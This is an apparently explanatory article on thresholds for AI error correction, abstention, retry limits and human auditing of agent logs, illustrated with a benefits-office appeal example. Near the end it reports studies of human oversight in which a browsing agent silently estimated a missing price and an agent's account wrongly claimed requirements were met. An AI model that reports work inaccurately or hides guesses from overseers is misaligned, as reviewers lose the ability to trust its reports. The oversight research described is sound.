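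Unneeded edits can be very common. The repair system in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) edited 98.1% of the answers that annotators had marked as hallucinated and 83.5% of those they had marked as clean. It is unclear how much harm the edits to clean answers did, because the model judges also found faults in most of those answers before any repair. The judges may have found errors that the annotators missed, or they may have been too strict.

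### What declining costs

Declining to answer can withhold a right answer, but it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that has the model decline a trivia question when its sampled answers disagree. The table gives shares of all questions before and after the rule is applied.

| Model | Wrong answers | Right answers |
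|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% → 11.3% | 77.0% → 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% → 6.9% | 67.1% → 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8% → 2.1% | 79.9% → 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.5% → 1.7% | 55.5% → 14.8% |

The rule worked well for Gemma, withholding few right answers, although it still let through half of the wrong ones. For Llama, it withheld more right answers than wrong ones. Qwen2.5 3B made almost no errors under the rule, but it declined more than 80% of the questions. At a benefits office, each right answer withheld could mean another call to a caseworker.

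### Finding the fault without fixing it

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested whether a system that notices damaged evidence can recover from it. Rahman prepared four versions of the evidence for each of 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies: one complete, one that had lost details through shortening, one with pieces missing, and one with conflicting material. The model GLM-5.2 then made a decision, audited it, and handled the case again in an escalation stage.

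| Evidence | Audit detected the damage | Escalation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | 48 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
| Pieces missing | 41 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 52 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

These counts cover only outputs in the required format, and about a third of all outputs failed that requirement.

The zeros are weak evidence against escalation in general. The escalation stage only called the same model again and couldn't restore the missing evidence. Rahman didn't test a new search, a different model or a human reviewer. Cases were also counted as detected or recovered based on the model's own reports. With the evidence gone, reporting no recovery may have been the right response, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model deferred safely.

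The same thing would happen in the appeal case if the assistant detected that its three pages were copies and sent only those pages to a second stage. The second stage would need a search tool or a caseworker to find the 60-day deadline.

### Where to place the trigger

In a system with several steps, an early error can change form before anyone checks it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this in a system that wrote financial reports in four stages. It extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, turned the results into prose and reviewed the text. They inserted 346 wrong numbers after the first stage and tried to detect them at every stage. They used two detectors, GPT-4o without access to the filings and a program that compared the numbers with reference data.

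| Stage | GPT-4o | Number comparison | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 23.7% of the inserted errors in the final text. The share that would reach a reader may be lower, because some errors probably disappeared before the final report. In a second experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, even though nothing had checked for them.

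In that second experiment, 58.4% of the errors remained after a single check at the end, compared with 16.2% when there was a check after each of the first three stages. The first of those three checks caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the choice of tool. Their comparison exaggerates the effect, because nothing could correct the errors that the final check reported. A final check that could send the report back might do much better. Checking early still makes sense, because a program can compare a raw figure directly with a filing, whereas a claim such as "costs rose 8.3%" has to be traced back through a calculation.

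Catching an error also didn't always fix the answer. In 87 of 266 cases, the system removed the wrong number but didn't replace it with the right one. Giving the next stage the correct value and its source, and checking that the value appears in the text, should make this less common.

A trigger therefore works best just after a step that brings in facts and before a step that transforms them. For a claimant whose letter is dated June 1, the assistant should check the "30 days" figure before using it to calculate July 1. A second check before the answer goes out can catch errors from later steps.

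An early alarm doesn't always need immediate action. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes AI agents that resolve some of their own errors in later steps. A system could let an agent continue with a harmless step, such as another search, but stop it before it sends a message or submits a form.

### Four actions in one system

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) presents CHARM, which monitors a five-stage process of searching, reasoning and answering. After an alarm, CHARM takes one of four actions, depending on the stage and the type of alarm.

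| Action | When CHARM uses it | Added cost | Detected errors resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again with a changed query | Stages 1 and 2 | 320 milliseconds on average | 88.4% |
| Ask an independent checker | Stages 3 to 5, if the source and consistency alarms are both above 0.7 | Twice the computation | 95.2% |
| Return to the last clean stage and rerun | Stages 4 and 5 in other cases | 1.8 times the execution | 91.7% |
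| Require enough confidence before continuing | Stage 3 in other cases | 38 milliseconds per stage | 74.1% |

The independent checker is a different model that sees only the question and the suspect claim, so the earlier reasoning can't influence it. It also consults its own copy of Wikipedia, which gives it evidence that the first model didn't have. By contrast, when GPT-4o reviewed its own final answers, it detected 12.8% of the errors and resolved 15.2% of those it detected.

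The success rates don't provide a ranking of the four actions, because each action suits different errors. The rates also cover only runs with errors, so they don't show how often CHARM's actions spoiled a right answer in the 5.3% of clean runs it flagged. Mishra planted the errors in the main tests. CHARM also flagged 38 of 50 failures that arose naturally.

CHARM's trigger has a weakness that follows from its arithmetic. It combines three alarm signals, each between 0 and 1:

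alarm = 0.4 × source + 0.4 × consistency + 0.2 × confidence

and acts at 0.55 or above. Even if the source check is certain of an error, it contributes only 0.4, so it can't trigger an action by itself. An assistant that stuck to "30 days" at every stage could therefore contradict the office's own page without raising an alarm. An operator can avoid this by adding a separate trigger for any conflict with an official source.

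### How many retries?

Mishra's routing procedure doesn't limit how often an action can repeat, so a system that keeps failing its own check can run indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential endless loops. One program kept requesting a plan from a model until the output had the right format, with no cap on attempts, time or cost. *Token Budgets* (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, and notes that retries costing a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Neither count measures how common the problem is in everyday use.

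Repeated repair can also make correct answers wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several stopping rules on school math problems. In its stress tests, the repair prompt didn't suit the task. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct.

| Test | No repair | Always five rounds | Estimated stopping point | Keep the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
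| Qwen2.5-3B, favorable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The estimated stopping point depends on the repair and spoilage rates, which the team measured on up to 300 labeled pairs of answers before and after repair. The system also has to estimate from a checker's votes whether the current answer is right. This estimate failed for Llama because the checker accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

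The keep-best rule needs no such estimate. The checker votes eight times on each answer, and a new answer replaces the old one only if it gets at least five more votes. In the favorable test, the rule lost about half of the gain from five rounds, but it avoided the collapse in both stress tests. It is a sensible default for operators who haven't yet measured how often their repairs do harm.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes a maximum number of attempts and a second limit that stops the process after several attempts without progress. Its design also records whether a run ended because it passed its check, used up its attempts, needed approval, was shut down, or couldn't run the check. Only a pass is evidence that the answer is acceptable. If a source site is offline, for example, the log should record that the check couldn't run, not that the answer failed it.

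The system also needs a rule for what to do at the limit. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested 217 questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had looped without answering, and forced an answer once an agent reached its step limit. Every run then produced an answer, but at the best limit only 43.8% of the answers were right. That may be acceptable on a benchmark, where a missing answer scores zero. For a question about an appeal deadline, the assistant could search the office's site once more and revise its answer once. If the answer still fails, the assistant could pass the question to a caseworker with the pages and failed attempts attached.

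## Where should the threshold be set?

A system should take corrective action on an answer when doing so has a lower expected loss than sending the answer unchanged. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *C* the loss from a wrong answer and *k* the loss from carrying out the corrective action. The action corrects a share *r* of wrong answers and makes a share *b* of right ones wrong.

Sending the answer has an expected cost of pC. Acting has an expected cost of

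k + C × [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)b]

because some wrong answers stay wrong and some right answers become wrong. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > (k/C + b) / (r + b)

Suppose a wrong appeal deadline counts as a loss of 100 units and a new search as a loss of 2. If the search repairs 60% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, the threshold is a 0.05/0.63, or about 8%, probability that the answer is wrong. If the search repaired no wrong answers but still spoiled 3% of right ones, the formula would give 0.05/0.03, or 167%. No probability is that high, so a new search would never be worthwhile.

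The rule also explains why revision lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on reading questions in Zhang's tests. Its repair rate of 35% and spoilage rate of 5% give a threshold of 12.5%, even ignoring the resources a second pass uses, but the model was wrong on only about 10% of the questions.

An office with several possible actions can compare their expected costs. Suppose a caseworker costs 10 units per question, corrects 95% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right answers wrong.

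| Chance the answer is wrong | Send it | Search again | Ask a caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 16.1 | 12.2 |

Searching is the cheapest choice between 8% and 18%, and asking a caseworker is the cheapest above 18%, so this office needs two thresholds. It should measure *r* and *b* on answers near those thresholds, because an action may repair doubtful answers more easily than confident ones.

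### A pilot can show that acting does harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used the same rule, treating the action as free (k = 0), to decide whether to switch on a correction system at all. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict when an AI agent would fail. When the critic predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

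The critic predicted failures very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. But its interventions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to below 39% on questions that require several steps of research.

The team recommends a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the interventions. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, which puts the threshold at 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The 89% failure rate was above the threshold, so the rule predicted a gain, and in the full test the success rate rose by up to 2.8 percentage points. The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent had few successes. Both rates depend on the critic as well as the correction, since a critic that raises fewer false alarms gives the correction fewer chances to ruin a success.

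### Chow's rule

If an action removes every error and spoils nothing, then r = 1 and b = 0, and the rule becomes

p > k/C

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for programs that can decline to classify an item, is to decline when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for declining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives the usual penalties: 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for an error and a value in between for declining. The rule suits abstention because a withheld answer can't mislead anyone. If the penalty is 2 for sending a claimant to the phone line and 100 for a wrong answer, the assistant should decline whenever the chance of an error is above 2%.

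Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer compared the expected value of treating a patient who may have a disease with that of not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the resulting threshold as

1 / (1 + B/H)

where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a free corrective action, the benefit is rC and the harm is bC, so the formula becomes b/(r + b), the rule that Vasudev and colleagues used.

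All these rules need the probability of an error, but most trust scores aren't probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, so a score needs to be accurate mainly near the threshold. For example, if declining costs a fifth as much as an error, a program should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 80%, so mistaking 88% for 96% doesn't change the decision. An operator can also do without probabilities by trying several thresholds on labeled answers and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

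### Turning an error target into a threshold

People may not agree on how serious a missed appeal is, so an office may find it easier to set a target, such as at most 10% errors among the answers it releases. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that use labeled answers to find a threshold for such a target, with a statistical guarantee.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version that works with any score:

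1. Collect a calibration set of questions like those the system will get, run the system on them and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Choose the target error rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail.
3. Fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
4. For each threshold, count the *n* answers it would release and how many of them are wrong.
5. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with confidence 1 − δ/K.
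6. Of the thresholds whose upper bound is at or below α, use the one that releases the most answers. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The upper bound is necessary because a threshold can look good by luck. The simplest one, known as Hoeffding's bound, is

observed error rate + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact bound based on the binomial distribution, takes more computation but is usually tighter. The table shows both bounds for an invented set of 1,000 answers from the benefits office, with a target of 10%, a δ of 5% and five thresholds.

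| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.6 | 850 | 51 | 6.0% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 76 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 10.3% |

With Hoeffding's bound, the office has to use a threshold of 0.7 and release 70% of its answers. With the exact bound, it can use 0.6 and release 85%. A threshold of 0.5 fails under both, even though its observed error rate is below the target.

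Strict targets require many labels. With these settings, even a threshold that released no wrong answers in calibration would need to have released at least 44 answers to meet a 10% target, and 228 to meet a 2% target.

### What the guarantee covers

If the office repeated this procedure with many calibration sets, at most 5% would produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. This guarantee holds only if the live questions come from the same population as the calibration questions, and if the model, prompt and score stay the same. It also depends on the labels being correct. If staff labeled answers using an outdated rulebook, the guarantee would apply to agreement with that rulebook.

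The guarantee limits the average error rate across released answers, not the risk of each answer. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 released 150 more answers, of which 23 (15%) were wrong. The guarantee allows this because the safer answers bring down the average. Chow's rule doesn't average the 150 answers with the safer ones, so it might withhold them. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a system can meet its target by withholding most of its correct answers.

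Some methods, such as the one in *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), guarantee a limit on the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, including those it doesn't answer in the total. If an assistant gets 100 questions and releases 20 answers, eight of them wrong, this share is only 8%, but 40% of the released answers are wrong.

The method samples several solutions, weights their votes by quality and declines to answer if the winning answer's share of the vote is too low. On school math problems, it declined fewer than 5% and was right on 90.1% of the rest, compared with 87.4% for weighted voting without abstention. The team also proves that declining can improve accuracy only if a larger share of right answers than of wrong answers passes the threshold. If a model's mistakes get as many votes as its correct answers, no threshold will improve accuracy.

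The share of all questions answered wrongly is easier to control because raising the threshold can only lower it, while the error rate among released answers can rise or fall. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) shows this by giving each released answer a loss of 1 − α if it is wrong and −α if it is right, where α is the target error rate. With a 10% target, a wrong answer adds 0.9 and a right one subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one wrong one. The system meets its target if the average loss is at or below zero. Raising the threshold may remove a right answer and raise this average, so the original proof for conformal risk control doesn't apply.

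Lin and Dong's method has a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, but it released 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than a method using Hoeffding's bound. With a target error rate of 15%, it released 46.2% of answers on one set of questions, with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% on another, with an average error rate of 13.8%.

### How much a system has to withhold

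No method can reach every target without withholding many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything and *s* the share of answers it releases. Released answers may contribute errors of at most αs, and withheld answers contribute at most 1 − s, which happens if they are all wrong. Therefore

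μ ≤ αs + (1 − s)

and the share withheld must be at least

1 − s ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model with an error rate of 0.24 has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers (0.14/0.90) to reduce the error rate among released answers to 0.10. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 240 errors, that means withholding 156 wrong answers and no right ones, which leaves 84 errors among 844 released answers. This minimum assumes a trust score that separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, so a real system has to withhold more.

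An operator can calculate this minimum from a labeled sample before choosing a score or a bound. If the minimum is already too high, the office needs a better model, better sources or a looser target.

Kotte tested how often a threshold could be guaranteed to keep the error rate within a target. The 716 configurations covered six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, six scores and four targets from 5% to 20%. Kotte could certify a threshold in 51 configurations using Hoeffding's bound, 72 using a bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, and 80 (11%) using a sequential test modeled on betting. In the main run, none of these thresholds gave an error rate above its target on the test data.

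The success rate is low mostly because the models made many errors. On seven of the eight datasets, average error rates were between 33% and 80%, far above every target. On the eighth, a data extraction task, the error rate was about 3% and certification was easy. Current models make fewer errors on many tasks, so an operator using one could expect to certify more often.

Kotte also combined the scores with a logistic regression. This raised the AUROC in 23 of 34 cases, but the average gain was only 0.004, and in the worst case the AUROC fell by 0.154. The combined score never yielded a certified threshold where every individual score had failed. All the scores measured features of the model's own output, such as token probabilities, agreement among samples and missing fields, so the test can't show whether adding a provenance signal would help.

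### When the average hides a bad subgroup

Suppose 90% of the questions to the benefits office are about opening hours and 10% are about appeal deadlines. If 1% of the released answers about opening hours are wrong and 40% of those about deadlines are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.9%. The office meets a 5% target while misinforming two out of five claimants who ask about a deadline. If a change in the law doubles the share of deadline questions to 20%, the overall error rate rises to 8.8%, even though the model is no worse at either kind of question.

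In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on school science questions with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold exceeded its 10% target in up to 47% of trials.

To fix this, they set a separate threshold for each group and use a stricter confidence level so that all the guarantees hold at the same time. The table shows the downside of this when the mix stayed the same.

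| Model | Answered, single threshold | Answered, group thresholds | Error rate, single threshold | Error rate, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The group thresholds withheld another 21 to 37% of all answers and brought error rates far below the 10% target, so the method was much stricter than necessary. The grouping is another weakness, because Salem and colleagues sorted questions by the model's own confidence, the same quantity that the thresholds use. When they repeated the test of the changed mix with difficulty ratings from another model, the single threshold still failed.

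Each group also needs enough labeled answers. Salem and colleagues set a minimum of 30, but under the strict confidence level for five groups, even a group with no errors needs 44 released answers to meet a 10% target. An office should therefore define only a few groups, based on the harm an error would cause. For example, appeal deadlines should have their own threshold, while opening hours and parking can share one.

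An operator can also group answers by how the samples agreed. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical system that takes eight samples and searches for evidence when they disagree. With Qwen3-8B, the first eight samples all agreed on 746 exam questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them. No threshold on agreement can remove these errors, because all eight samples agreed.

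To score a unanimous answer, the ProbeGuard method checks whether the reasons behind the eight votes support one another, then searches for evidence against the answer and asks the model again. Wrong unanimous answers changed in 14 to 27% of these tests, compared with 3 to 6% for right ones. Contested answers have their own score and threshold, and the system declines to answer if the samples never agree.

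With a 15% error target, ProbeGuard released 55% of the unanimous exam answers, with an observed error rate of 9%. Releasing all of them would also have met the target, since only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. ProbeGuard withheld much of the rest because it had too little calibration data to prove this. With more data from the same kind of exam, it could release about nine in ten.

### Choosing a threshold from the data that certify it

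Fixing the candidate thresholds in advance matters because a search through many tends to find one that looks good by luck. If the office tries every score in its calibration set as a threshold, it may choose one just above a run of wrong answers that won't appear at the same scores in live traffic.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) gives an exact example of this. It examines an existing method that tries every observed score as a threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes a test on the same data. In the example, which has 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, the true error rate averages 20.8%. This small excess is enough to show that the method doesn't guarantee its target.

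Their remedy is to split the labeled answers into three parts. They use the first to propose thresholds and the second to certify a cautious one as a safe starting point. They can then use the third to loosen the threshold and accept a limited number of additional answers. The limit depends on how far the starting point's error rate is below the target, so that the expected error rate would stay within the target even if all the added answers were wrong.

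The table compares the team's better variant with the older method at a 20% target. Each cell gives the share of answers released, followed by the error rate among them.

| Model and questions | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, common sense | 100.0%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trivia | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

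The older method stayed close to its target in practice, and the new method can withhold nearly all the answers to meet its guarantee. Standard tests on preselected thresholds are simpler, and they released more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Their guarantee is also more useful because it applies to the threshold the operator deploys, while the new method's guarantee applies to an average over the thresholds that different calibration sets would produce.

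*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) also requires candidate thresholds that don't depend on the calibration data, and it issues no certificate if no threshold passes. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses the same data to propose and test thresholds for its reported results, but notes that the exact guarantee requires separate data.

Published procedures don't always follow this advice. Dong and Shinnou's proof assumes a fixed list of thresholds and divides δ by its length, but their pseudocode tries every observed score and uses the full δ each time. In tests by Salem and colleagues, the single threshold was supposed to miss its target in at most 5% of trials but missed it in 9 to 11%, even with an unchanged mix of questions. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Choosing among 100 thresholds without correcting for their number could also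 have contributed, as could chance variation in the test questions.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A system that monitors a long answer computes a new score every few words. With a single threshold, small changes in the score could switch a correction on and off repeatedly. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there.

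Contrastive decoding, an established correction, compares the model's usual token scores with its scores under conditions that encourage hallucination, such as a distorted image. It then favors tokens that the real image supports. Using it at every step can damage correct descriptions, so HALMES is meant to apply it only when needed. A small classifier estimates the risk of an upcoming hallucination from how much attention the model gives to the image, the prompt and its own earlier text.

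The correction starts after the risk has stayed above a high threshold for a set number of steps, and stops after it has stayed below a lower threshold for a set number of steps. Otherwise, it stays as it was, on or off. To choose the thresholds, the team limits the share of normal passages that the classifier may flag, then picks the pair that catches the largest share of risky passages within that limit.

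The table shows the settings the team compared on a small set of images.

| False-alarm budget | Gap between thresholds | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 46% |
| 15% | 0.10 | 49% |
| 5% | none | 41% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 46% |

The stricter budget did better, which fits the idea that unneeded corrections do harm. The evidence that a gap of 0.10 helps is weaker. Gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 both did worse than no gap, and there is no obvious reason why only the value between them should help, so chance may explain part of its advantage.

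With a 5% budget, the correction was still active for about 70% of the steps in a separate test. The budget applies only to validation passages that end just before the model names an object, and live text contains many other passages. Operators should therefore measure how often a trigger fires in actual use.

The benefits assistant could use the same design when drafting a long letter. It might start checking every claim against the office's site when the trust score falls below 0.60 and stop only when the score rises above 0.70. Small changes between those thresholds, such as from 0.64 to 0.66, would then neither start nor stop the checks. For a single short answer, one threshold is enough.

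### When to set a new threshold

An operator needs to recalibrate whenever the scores or the errors behind them may have changed. Reasons include:

- a new model or prompt, or a change in how the system computes the score
- new sources or a different search tool
- a different mix of questions or users
- a change in the facts, such as a new appeal deadline
- a change in the cost of errors or in how well the corrective action works

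A detector trained on one model can perform badly on another. When Hu and colleagues applied a HALMES classifier trained on InternVL3.5-8B to Qwen3VL-8B, it flagged 34% of normal passages, compared with 13% for a classifier trained on Qwen3VL-8B.

New questions can cause the same problem. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example from trivia to real search queries. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The test was especially hard because the models had error rates of 40% to 84% on the new datasets. By Kotte's formula, meeting the target would have required withholding at least a third of answers in the easiest case and 82% in the hardest. The old thresholds didn't reflect these minimums, so an operator should label a sample of the new questions and recalculate the minimum before relying on an old threshold.

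Adjusting the threshold after each labeled answer didn't help with the transfers, and 14 of 16 still missed the target. With milder changes, it reduced failures from 15 of 25 cases to one. But the formula in Kotte's paper lowers the threshold after a wrong answer, which would release more answers when errors are rising. This may be a misprint, so the sign is worth checking before using the formula.

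Kotte also tested a monitor that is told whether each answer was right, including the ones it withheld, and releases answers only while it can certify that the error rate is within the target. The error rate never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers. In easier conditions, where the model made few enough errors for the target to be achievable, the monitor still released 65 to 97% of answers.

Kotte proves that a system can't give this kind of guarantee under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it releases. Checking every withheld answer would remove much of the benefit of automation. Random checks of both released and withheld answers wouldn't provide the same guarantee, but they would show whether the error rate had changed and whether the threshold was now withholding answers that claimants could safely have received.

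## Can a human auditor follow the decision?

An auditor can follow a decision if the log contains enough information to repeat each step that led to it. A score of 0.60 alone isn't enough, because it could come from disagreement among the samples, weak sources or a software error. The table shows a fuller log entry for the appeal question, with fictional times and version numbers.

| Field | Entry |
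|---|---|
| Question | "How long do I have to appeal?", July 11, 10:42 |
| System | Model version, prompt version 12, temperature 1 |
| Samples | Full text of ten answers |
| Grouping | 30 days: samples 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10; 60 days: samples 3, 9; 14 days: sample 6 |
| Sources | Saved pages A to D, with web addresses, retrieval times and hashes |
| Support verdicts | A, B and C support "30 days"; D contradicts it |
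| Copies | B and C match A, so the three count as one origin |
| Consistency signal | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Provenance signal | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Trust score | (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60, scoring rule version 4 |
| Threshold | 0.65, version 3, in force since May 4 |
| Action | New search limited to the office's own site |
| Second attempt | Page D supports "60 days"; ten of ten new samples agree; score 1.00 |
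| Outcome | Sent "You have 60 days to appeal" at 10:43 |

The log must include the full text of the samples because a second run would give different answers, and the provider may have replaced the model in the meantime. It must also include version numbers because the threshold can change. If the office had used a threshold of 0.55 until May 4, the answer "30 days" would have passed in April with a score of 0.60. An auditor who applied the July threshold to that answer would wrongly conclude that the system had broken its own rule.

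The auditor reads the ten answers to check that the software grouped them correctly, reads the four pages to see whether each supports or contradicts "30 days", and then recalculates both signals and their average. The last two rows show whether the corrective action gave the claimant the right deadline. The entry shows why the system rejected "30 days", but not why the model tends to give that answer.

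### How an auditor finds the copies

The outcome depended on treating pages B and C as copies, so the auditor should check this independently. The auditor can strip out the menus and footers and count how many of page A's five-word sequences also appear on each of the other pages. Suppose page A has 180 of these sequences, and page B contains 171 of them, page C 162 and page D only four. Comparing hashes would usually miss a copy on another website, because a different header and menu change the hash.

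High overlap alone doesn't prove copying, since independently written pages can share long passages if they quote the same regulation. The auditor therefore looks for shared errors. If A, B and C all misspell the name of the same form and list a phone number that the office no longer uses, they almost certainly share an origin. Publication dates can suggest who copied whom. All three pages may also derive from an older one that the search didn't find, but they would still count as one origin.

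With one origin on each side, the provenance signal is 0.50 and the score is 0.60, as logged. Word matching can miss a rewritten page, so the auditor should also compare names, numbers and mistakes.

### Following a claim to its evidence

The appeal entry fits on one page, but an AI agent that searches, writes code and edits files for an hour can leave a log too long to read. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool that turns such a log into a graph, so that a reviewer can start at a claim and work back to its evidence. The graph has three layers:

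- **Trace records** are the logged messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary software extracts from the session.
- **Evidence nodes** group related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get their own nodes.
- **Workflow nodes** group evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting data, checking a result or stating a conclusion.

Six kinds of link connect the nodes. An earlier item can frame a later one by setting its requirements, or inform it by shaping what the agent does next. A step can use a file or produce one. A later test can check a result, and evidence can support a claim. The "supports" link, which PROV lacks, would connect page D to "60 days" in the appeal case.

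Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions in which GPT-5.5 worked as a coding agent. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how existing functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and tested it. Its final message reported a single passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behavior.

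A language model builds the upper two layers and chooses the links, so a link marked "supports" can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the graph as an aid to auditing and keep the original records open to the reviewer. They report no tests with people and no comparison with an ordinary log. They leave for future work whether LEDGER would build the same graph twice from the same session. The two examples show that a reviewer can trace a claim this way, but they don't show that reviewers find more errors by doing so.

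### Do better displays help people find errors?

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that browses the web and displays its steps and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display while the agent worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

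In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three new displays. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

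For the third study, the team combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four answers with the original display and four with the new one. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
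|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than without it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody using it rejected a right answer. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but with so few people the data are also compatible with no speed-up. Among people who missed an error, confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero.

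The check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The team prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green check mark. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could browse the web and redo the task, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. In the appeal case, a green check mark next to "a source supports this answer" would be accurate for "30 days" but would reassure the reader about the wrong deadline.

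### More evidence can lower trust without changing behavior

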